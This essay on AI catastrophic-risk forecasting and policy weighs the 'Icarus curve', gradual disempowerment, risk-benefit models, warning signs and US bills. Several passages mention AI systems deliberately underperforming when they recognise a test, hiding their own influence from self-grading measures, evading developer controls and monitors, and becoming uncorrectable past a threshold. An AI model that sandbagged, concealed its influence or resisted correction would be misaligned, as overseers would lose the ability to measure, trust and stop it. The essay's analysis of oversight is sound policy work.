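| Steady gain | People can still correct AI that outdoes them (premise 3 is false) |
| Plateau | AI never outdoes people, or people stop building it first (premise 2 is false) |
| Faster gain after superintelligence | Nobody can overrule AI, but it cares about people (premise 4 is false) |
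| Rise broken by smaller disasters | People lose control only of some systems, and recover it (premise 3 is partly false) |
| Slow loss of human influence | AI's products improve while the institutions around them get worse (premise 1 is partly false) |

Makrehchi's history of technology supports a forecast of steady gains, but he expects them only in AI's typical effects. He also sees a small risk of a true break from that pattern, so his forecast too includes more than one possible outcome.

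According to the survey of economists' models in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), growth forecasts range from modest gains in productivity to explosive growth, and bottlenecks could hold back even very capable AI. If AI's abilities plateaued, its benefits would not plateau immediately, because firms take years to make full use of a new technology. Shapira, who wants something close to a deliberate plateau, thinks existing AI could create trillions of dollars more in value from uses people have already found.

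The prediction that benefits will grow faster after superintelligence is harder to defend than it looks in the table. Shapira argues that even aligned superintelligences would end in a lethal balance, so an optimist answering him would also have to explain why the superintelligences' owners would not fight.

A series of smaller disasters could make society safer or weaken it. Steam boiler explosions killed many people, but each one gave engineers another chance to learn. According to a summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects AI's lesser harms (manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights) to accumulate and reinforce one another until society can no longer absorb a shock. The two cases differ in whether people can repair the damage from one disaster before the next.

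### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without a jump in AI's abilities or an AI rebellion. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because those institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and a company needs workers and customers. That reason weakens if AI does the work.

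The process could spread across society. People would lose their jobs and then their say in economic decisions. AI would produce more of the culture that shapes what they want, and officials would rely on AI to run an efficient state that no longer needed public participation. Each change would make the others harder to resist. Nathan Labenz, a host of Shapira's June livestream, said it might begin with people sensibly letting AI run their companies because it does the job better.

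Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of power shrinks compared with AI's, though they may be getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even what they need. Growing prosperity can hide the first stage, so a chart of wellbeing might look like the early part of the Icarus curve, while a second line on the chart, showing how much people could still change if they wanted to, would already be falling. Wellbeing is a poor warning signal on either forecast because it can rise before the harm appears.

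Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat society as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and almost none that slow the process. People who lost out to new machines have fought back before. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and a strike by American screenwriters. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

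He calls the most dramatic possibility a social singularity, a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect superintelligence. They might restrict AI so severely that superintelligence never arrives, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but resistance may not succeed. The Luddites lost, and he acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. Resistance also usually needs a grievance. People losing jobs and status under gradual disempowerment have one, but on the Icarus curve life keeps improving until the collapse, so most people would have a reason to resist only if they believed a forecast of it and feared what was coming. The risk that nobody acts is therefore greater on the Icarus curve.

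### Whether anything could count against the curve

Optimists also expect AI's benefits to be rising at present. Someone could therefore object that the predicted curve is unfalsifiable, since any benefits can be counted as part of the rise and any harms as the start of the collapse.

Two different forecasts can give the same description of the present. Two doctors may agree that a patient feels well but disagree about whether he has a tumour, and a scan could show which of them is right before he feels ill. The objection would succeed only if no observation before the collapse could distinguish the Icarus curve from rival forecasts.

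Shapira predicts that AI will stop being reliably helpful once it steers outcomes better than people do, and this prediction can be tested. AI that outperformed people at long, open-ended tasks and remained correctable would count against it. For example, an AI might run a company for a year, against competitors, better than good human managers could. Its owners might then order it to close its most profitable division and hand over control to a successor with different aims. If many such systems obeyed, including some that had a real opportunity to resist, premise 3 would look much weaker. Obedience from systems that had no such opportunity would be weaker evidence, for the same reasons that any clean record is limited evidence.

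Shapira could reply that those systems had not quite reached the threshold. That might be true, but the objection would be fair if he gave the same reply after every success. He could avoid it by naming in advance the tasks he thinks no correctable AI will be able to do.

Some evidence already counts slightly against him. On the livestream, Shapira said that a few months earlier he would have called fragility the weak point of all AI models, because their small mistakes pile up over a long task. He thought Claude Fable was better at fixing its errors, and that teams of agents, including one for quality control, might overcome the problem. AI can now work for days and usually still stops when told to, though this evidence comes mostly from tasks with clearer goals than running a company.

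He also said that three years earlier he would have favoured a pause, but "we kind of gambled and won". Getting through those years, like getting through decades without a nuclear war, is weak evidence about how large the risk was. Even if the risk had been 10% a year, the world would have had a 73% chance of getting through all three years.

Makrehchi proposes testing whether AI is leaving the normal pattern by checking whether simple trends still predict its performance, whether computing power, energy and data still limit it, and whether schools, law and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Signs that AI is leaving the pattern would count against steady gain, but their absence would do little to refute the Icarus curve, which allows orderly progress right up to the threshold.

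The philosopher Toby Ord expects clearer warnings than Shapira does. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks that if progress is gradual, people near the threshold will be able to see the danger in what existing systems can already do. On his view, the last period of rising benefits should also look alarming.

### The gamble at each step

Shapira treats each new generation of AI as another bet and asks, "Should we keep betting until we lose?" In the simplest version of the bet, a further step raises the value of the whole future by a fraction g but has a probability p of losing everything. If the future is worth 1 without the step, its expected value with the step is

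(1 − p)(1 + g).

The step is worth taking only if this product is more than 1. If g is 5%, a 1% risk gives 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, so the step is worth taking. A 10% risk gives 0.90 × 1.05, or 0.945, so it is not. The risk must be below g/(1 + g), which is about 4.8% in this example.

The rule gives disturbing advice when applied repeatedly. If each step brings a 5% gain and a 1% risk of ruin, the expected value after 100 steps is about 48 times the original, but the chance of having survived is only 37%. After 500 steps, that chance is under 1%. The rule still recommends the next step, because the enormous gain in the few futures that survive outweighs ruin in all the others.

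The Icarus curve also creates a problem by concentrating the risk in one place. Suppose 99 steps are safe and the hundredth has a 50% chance of ending everything. The average risk is 0.5% a step, so someone who used the average would approve all hundred. They need to know the risk of the next step, which they can't learn from a record of safe steps.

### When waiting only delays the gain

So far the choice has been between taking a step now and never taking it. If people can take it later, they lose only the gain they would have had while waiting.

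If the future holds 1,000 equally good years and a step would make each of them 5% better, delaying the step by a year loses 5% of one year out of a total worth 1,050 years, or about 0.005%. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one chance in 21,000. For someone who cares only about the next 50 years, the threshold is about one chance in 1,000. So taking the step with a 1% risk now is a mistake if a year of research would reduce the risk to 0.8%, even though the step passed the earlier test.

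The calculation assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the wait and that somebody uses the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of each month spent with an AI system of a given ability from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and does not by itself reduce the second, so it makes AI safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra time.

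In Gan's example, which takes its risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under an alternative plan, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops AI at its original pace, up to a year late, using a smaller share of its computing power because the total has grown. This plan reduces the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

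Bostrom thinks calculations like these undercount the people who die while others wait. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises average life expectancy as long as p, the chance that it kills everyone, is below about 97%, because (1 − p) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

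This cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would allow a risk of 33%. Near the 97% limit, everybody would almost certainly die at once, and a patient could sensibly refuse an operation with those odds even if it raised average life expectancy. When Bostrom allows for a delay during which AI gets safer, the best wait is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He counts only people who already exist, and notes that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom is defending "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

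### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Whether the gamble is worth taking also depends on how much a richer life is worth to people who are already fairly comfortable. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models this question by assuming that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% historically in the United States, and that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction.

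He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. A 1% risk of losing everything therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, so it is best not to start.

As people get richer, they have more to lose. With a 1% risk they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

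- If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. People should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.
- If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit that no amount of wealth can exceed. They should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance.

This version of the model spreads the risk evenly over the years of use, whereas Shapira places nearly all of it at the threshold. Jones has a second version that is closer to the Icarus curve, in which people face a single risk when they adopt the technology. It gives the highest risk worth accepting:

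| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people whose wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger one, because the gain, like the danger, then affects how long people live. If the single risk were 50%, nobody with a γ of 2 or 3 should accept it on any of these terms.

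The last result changes if people care much more about the distant future. Without medical progress, they should accept almost no risk, because so much is at stake. But if AI also halved the death rate, Jones finds that they should accept a risk of over 90%, since all later generations would live longer too. This strange conclusion relies partly on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also says that his annual risks are "completely made up", and that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. His model is more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding whether to go ahead.

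### Whether safety work raises the height of the fall

Safety research makes the gamble better if it reduces the risk and nothing else changes, but people may respond to safer AI by taking bigger risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might therefore lead them to launch an AI they would otherwise have held back.

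*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, goes further. It describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones.

Cappelen and colleagues think AI may be in the same position. In their argument, a serious failure is certain, a more powerful AI will do more damage when it fails, and safety measures postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, ask which premise to reject, and consider three kinds of reply.

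Optimists say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing all harm requires much more precision than causing it. Even if AI helped with both equally, the ability to cause harm would sometimes get ahead. A brief lead would do more damage the later it came, as it would if Superman and Lex Luthor both kept getting stronger and Luthor briefly pulled ahead.

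Another reply is to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could do this for a very powerful AI, since causing damage is much easier than undoing it. But they concede that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent a fall and soften it, and that these could be a great idea.

The remaining replies are that people might learn from the first failure, that the benefits of AI might outweigh it, or that the worst outcome might be coming anyway. In that last case, people should still prevent lesser disasters before then, just as they should save a village from a terrorist even if they can't save the city he will attack next. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the same problem returns each time the benefits rise again, that the benefits are speculative, and that nobody can be sure the worst outcome is coming. They add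 that AI that seems safe attracts money, which might make the worst outcome happen sooner.

The weakest premise is that failure is certain. If safety work made a failure 50% more damaging but cut its probability from 100% to 60%, the expected damage would fall by 10%. The response about learning is also weak, because a climber who has fallen once may choose an easier route or stay on the ground.

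The argument applies only partly to the Icarus curve. Cappelen and colleagues note that if damage has a maximum, their reasoning holds only up to the height at which a fall becomes fatal. Shapira forecasts that any fall from beyond that threshold is fatal, so climbing higher would not make it worse. Below the threshold, the argument is a good reason to be wary of repairs that make AI look safer without making it easier to correct. The break-ins of 2026 were small falls below the threshold, and they led Anthropic to restrict its tests and examine its training. If the company had earlier taught its models only to avoid getting caught, it would have had less reason to do either, and its next models would have been more capable. The argument does not count against work that helps people stop an AI system, since that work lets them end the climb.

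## What "until" requires of policy and conduct

The rule "treat AI as a regular technology until it becomes superintelligent" only works if people change course before AI reaches that threshold. By premise 3, people can no longer overrule AI once it crosses the threshold, so a government that noticed the crossing and ordered a shutdown would be too late. A workable version of the rule is to treat AI as regular until an earlier sign that people can observe and have agreed on in advance.

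The sign also has to appear early enough for people to measure it, decide what it means and respond before AI becomes superintelligent, because AI keeps improving while they do this.

### Candidate signs

The length of the tasks that AI can complete alone is the easiest sign to track, since METR already measures it. Suppose governments agreed to act when AI could do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, or a working week. If task length kept doubling every four months, they would have just under two years before AI could do tasks that take 2,000 hours, or a working year. If the doubling time fell to two months, they would have about 11 months.

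This sign can give a false alarm, because a long task need not be dangerous. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 11 days, but a computer could check every line they wrote. The sign can also fail to appear when there is danger, since a group of AI systems could carry out a harmful project as thousands of short, unimpressive tasks. An AI that recognised a test could stop early on purpose. METR also has a shortage of long tasks, so the measure is least precise at the task lengths that would matter most to governments.

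The share of AI research done by AI is closer to what people fear, because recursive self-improvement would shorten the warning from every other sign. Sceptics also take this sign seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, but the joint statement in Asterisk quotes them as saying that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

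Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 shows how much such a measure depends on definitions. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks, mostly from July's internal work records, and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, but did none of it fully autonomously. A law that took effect when AI did "half of AI research" would therefore already apply if it counted collaboration, but would be far from applying if it counted only work that Claude led or did autonomously.

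If a law used the measure, companies would have a reason to keep a person nominally in charge of each project. A model would also be grading the evidence of its own influence, and could hide that influence. The amount of output is no better a measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that Anthropic's engineers were delivering eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity was unclear.

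The ability to run a business unaided is the sign closest to Shapira's idea of outcome steering, and it can be measured in money. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

A business's results are an unreliable measure of an AI's ability. The business can fail because a bank refuses to give an AI an account, or succeed because it happened to sell the right product that year. A capable human employee may be making the decisions without anyone noticing. The test is also slow. If the length of tasks AIs can do doubled every four months, then by the end of a year-long trial, newer AIs could do tasks eight times as long as the tested one could at the start. An AI that could make a billion dollars without help might already be past the threshold, so a test that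 demanding can't be relied on as a warning. Running a small shop would be a better test than running a large company.

Governments could instead watch how well people supervise AI. In August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, IT之家 reported. A second system, which checks work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed the 50 or so with the highest priority. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. The number of transcripts people read is less ambiguous. If agents' work keeps growing but the number of human reviewers doesn't, people are delegating more of the supervision to AI.

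Since each sign can fail to appear in time, governments could act on whichever appears first. Suppose that each of three independent signs has a 60% chance of appearing in time if the danger is real, and a 20% chance of appearing if it isn't. The chance that all three miss a real danger is 0.4³, or about 6%, but the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A policy that misses few real dangers would therefore produce frequent false alarms, so the response to the first sign should do little harm if the alarm is false. One such response is a pause of a few months while outsiders investigate.

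### How much warning the response needs

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft US law, would take effect 18 months after it passed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Anthropic's measure of the share of research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026. If Congress had passed the draft that August and the share had kept rising at the same pace, it would have reached 100% in February 2028, just as most of the rules took effect.

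The trend may not continue in a straight line, since new methods often spread along an S-curve. If the ratio of AI-led work to other work kept multiplying by about 35 every six months, as it did between February and August, AI-led work would pass 90% of the total by February 2027. If the remaining work is much harder and the pace falls to a quarter of that, the share would be only about 45% after 18 months.

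We can use the straight line to work out how far the measure would move before different responses took effect. Suppose it takes one month to collect the figures, six months to pass a law, and one month to issue an order under an existing law.

| What exists when the sign appears | Months until the response takes effect | Rise in the measure meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 1 + 6 + 18 = 25 | 104 points |
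| A new law whose rules start in 18 months | 18 | 75 points |
| A power to issue emergency orders | 1 + 1 = 2 | 8 points |

In the first case, no level of the measure would be early enough, because the share would rise by more than 100 percentage points before the government acted. With emergency powers, a government could wait until the share was quite high and still act before it reached 100%. Nobody knows how that point relates to the threshold, and the figures come from one company's assessment of itself, but the comparison between rows doesn't depend much on either. Legislators who are unsure whether superintelligence is close can pass emergency powers now and decide later whether to use them.

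The draft partly does this, since it would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. But those powers might take effect long before the government has evaluators who could tell the Secretary when to use them.

### Measures that suit either forecast

The *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about how long AI will stay normal, but their joint statement also contains six points about what to do, numbered 6 to 11:

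- **Alignment (6).** Alignment is an unsolved problem, and tests often miss misaligned behaviour. People should fund research on it, treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and build controls that would work even if alignment failed.
- **Critical systems (7).** Today's AI should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.
- **Openness (8).** Developers should disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
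- **Government expertise (9).** Governments need staff who can evaluate AI, follow its spread and coordinate defences.
- **Diffusion (10).** The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings benefits, teaches people about AI's weaknesses and helps defenders prepare.
- **Secret progress (11).** A rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

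These points avoid the problem of deciding when to switch, because each is worthwhile whether or not the threshold is near. Audits help find ordinary faults, and the same auditors could notice that a company had handed its research to AI. Point 11 matters most for the rule about "until", because a sign is useless if only the company can see it.

The two sides agree less deeply than the list suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment to keep working, while the forecasters expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The forecasters also think it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, once it has been rigorously proven safe. Point 7 will be hard to keep in the meantime, because every company that lets AI lead its research is moving towards the kind of AI control that the signatories oppose.

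### Preparations that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for much more than misaligned AI, and that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate the strain this would cause, they imagine the last century sped up tenfold. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and far riskier.

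MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people could leave some of these problems for aligned superintelligence to solve. But others, such as new weapons, may arrive before it does, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. For example, rival countries are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it. A slow institution also can't reform itself during a crisis that lasts a weekend.

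They recommend starting now on several things:

- spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries
- building AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions
- removing rules that stop governments from using advanced AI
- working out laws for the rights of digital minds and for property in space.

The early tasks are a small burden compared with the consequences of improvising, but some conflict with other plans. For example, spreading advanced chips across more countries makes it harder for one government to seize control of AI, but may also make a worldwide halt harder to enforce.

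Narayanan and Kapoor see less need to look so far ahead, because they think people will be better able to prepare for what comes next once AI is as advanced as their normal-technology scenario describes. The AI Futures Project replies that people often regret having waited. Its American examples are abandoned nuclear power that would now help with climate change, a $36 trillion federal debt, bacteria that resist almost all antibiotics, and cities that built too few houses. It also argues that even if the crisis were 50 years away, leaving it for one's children would be a betrayal.

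These examples make a persuasive case against neglect, but they were chosen in hindsight. People remember the problems they failed to prepare for and forget the preparations that turned out to be pointless, such as the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976. The better argument for early work on AI is that some of it, such as training a thousand AI evaluators, takes a government a long time no matter how urgent the problem becomes.

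### Resilience or a halt

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with unexpected developments. The policies they favour include better defences against cyberattacks, more open-source AI and more research into which risks are real. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that it would concentrate the market and create single points of failure, which would make ordinary AI harms worse. If AI stays normal, people would suffer those added harms with no benefit in return.

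They also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider estimates of AI catastrophe too subjective to justify restrictions. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact.

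The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction fails. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a non-speculative risk, yet forecasters disagree about that too. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also points out that harms Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to address, such as the loss of social trust, are just as uncertain. It accuses them of treating deep uncertainty as proof of safety.

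It doubts that wide access makes a society more resilient, either. After a terrorist attack, a government could tighten financial sanctions faster if finance ran through a few large banks rather than thousands of cryptocurrencies. And defensive AI doesn't help if it is misaligned, since it might make a deal with the attacker's AI.

Resilience against criminals and accidents would be worth funding even if Shapira were right. It helps less against the risk described in premise 3. A hospital with backup records can keep operating without its AI system, but that is only useful if somebody can still switch the AI off.

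Yudkowsky, Soares and Shapira want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence while people keep using present AI. This puts the sign to stop treating AI as a regular technology as early as possible, since any system more capable than today's would count. Policymakers would not have to guess which step is the last safe one, but society would forgo the most benefit if the danger is far away or imaginary.

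Shapira stresses that the agreement must be reached democratically, with the support of voters or their elected leaders. He thinks critics have misrepresented Yudkowsky as calling for air strikes on data centres. In his account, a treaty would come first. If somebody broke it, inspectors would ask them to shut down peacefully, and force, including an air strike, would be used only if they refused everything else. The explanation is fair, but a treaty that relies on the threat of force could start a war if the violator had nuclear weapons.

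A halt also needs a measurable threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation required to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, so after three years the same chips could do what once took 27 times as many. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

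People would disagree somewhat less if both choices were reversible. A society that pauses by mistake can start again, though Narayanan and Kapoor would reasonably worry that officials seldom give up emergency powers. But if premise 3 is true, crossing the threshold by mistake is irreversible. Someone who gives premise 3 even a modest probability should therefore accept some false alarms, but not an unlimited number, since each one delays medicines and other benefits and makes people less likely to respond to the next.

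Anthropic has endorsed something in between. The company wants the option of a verifiable, worldwide pause in development, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on a slower pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers its figures partly to inform that debate, and mentions plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what the company's own risk assessors have.

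### Triggers in company policies and US bills

Many developers have already tried to write "until" into their own rules. In a typical safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, then tests each new model for it and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. This is a capability trigger because it depends on what the model can do, even if no one has been hurt.

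Under a voluntary commitment, the company sets the trigger, tests whether it has been met and can change the commitment. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the law firm Cravath's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), the company would no longer commit in all circumstances to unilaterally delaying research and development that it considered potentially dangerous. Anthropic has a reasonable argument that stopping alone achieves little if competitors continue. But that argument gets stronger as competition increases, so a company is least likely to keep a voluntary commitment when competition is strongest.

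Laws could bind every company. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws make developers' plans visible but largely let developers choose the trigger. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, Senator John Kennedy proposed a "kill switch" and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None of these competing ideas had a timetable for a vote in September, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

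More detailed proposals followed, and they differ in what would allow the government to act:

| Proposal | Main trigger or power | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Emergency orders against serious and immediate danger; binding standards and limits on the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before any advanced model's release | Independent organisations |
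| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of large-scale harm | Independent evaluators, whom companies may pay |

Anthropic's draft has the narrowest trigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

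A trigger based on harm protects companies from officials who dislike a model for political reasons, and a court can apply it. It works well for risks that build up visibly. But an AI might give no clear evidence of imminent harm until it was ready to prevail, so under premise 3 this trigger could come too late. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

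The SAFE AI Act's emergency power also depends on harm, since the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". But the draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

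A limit on speed doesn't require anyone to know where the threshold is. At the recent pace, task length would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 in a little over two years. A rule that allowed one doubling a year would stretch that period to about seven years. The limit would still rely on one of the misleading signs above to measure growth, and other countries would need to adopt something similar.

The SAFE AI Act would also require government evaluators to test models before companies used them internally. A model can speed up AI research without ever being released, so a rule that applies only at release would miss it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and dozens of allies likewise asked for independent examination of models before both internal and external use.

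*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of AI hazards, like the one governments already use for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. National laboratories and security agencies would publish the hazard levels within six months, including levels for loss of control, with safeguards for each. Of these plans, this one comes closest to an official definition of "until". The hard part would be writing the levels for loss of control, because nobody has yet seen the event at the top of the AI scale, whereas germs have caused known outbreaks.

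### Using and paying for today's AI

Holding this view has changed surprisingly little about how Shapira lives. He would bring forward things he wants to do before he dies and feels comfortable spending somewhat more now, but he still saves for retirement because the world may not end. He thinks people should have children when they otherwise would. He rejects violence, partly because killing an executive would not change the policy on building AI.

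The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people with such fears should bet against the US economy. Shapira doesn't see why this follows. On the Icarus curve, the bet would lose money during the rise, and after the collapse there might be nobody left to pay the winnings.

Using AI is a harder case. Shapira can consistently trust existing models and fear later ones, but his subscription helps pay for the later ones. His preference for the "absolute latest" AI makes this worse, because customers who always move to the newest model give companies a reason to build the next. People who depend on AI for their work may also become less willing to support a halt.

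The defence that he is only one customer is weaker than it sounds when the harm would fall on everybody. Suppose a company earns $50 billion in a year, and this brings the threshold forward by one year. A year of a $20 monthly subscription then accounts for about 0.15 seconds of the change. Across eight billion people, that adds up to about 38 years of human life. If crossing the threshold has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from a year's subscription is about 19 years of life.

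The calculation leaves out every benefit of AI, including those of an earlier superintelligence that went well. It also exaggerates the effect of revenue, because investors might replace most of what customers withheld, and rival companies would keep going. If only 1% of the effect remained, the loss would fall to about ten weeks of life. Someone could reasonably think the true figure is close to zero, but only because the money is replaceable, since a small share of an enormous harm can still be large.

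There is also a good case for using AI. A patient who refuses a better diagnosis will certainly suffer and may not delay superintelligence at all. People who use AI can describe it accurately, which makes their warnings more credible, and the signatories of the joint statement expect AI's spread to help defenders. Most importantly, a person can want a rule that binds everybody without following it while others don't. Someone who campaigns for a carbon tax can still drive to work, as long as they would accept the tax. Shapira meets this condition, because he welcomed the ban on Claude Fable even though he likes using the newest models.

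Ordinary use is therefore consistent with the view, though someone who holds it has some reason to avoid paying for upgrades they don't need. Investing in a leading AI company or helping to train its next model is much harder to justify on the same grounds, because the purpose is to produce the more capable AI they want to prevent.

Anyone who gives an AI agent access to their email and bank account also faces the problem of when to switch, on a small scale. The agent may handle both well for months, and each month its owner has less practice at doing without it. A sensible owner would set a spending limit on the first day, keep the ability to cancel the agent's access, and occasionally check that it works.
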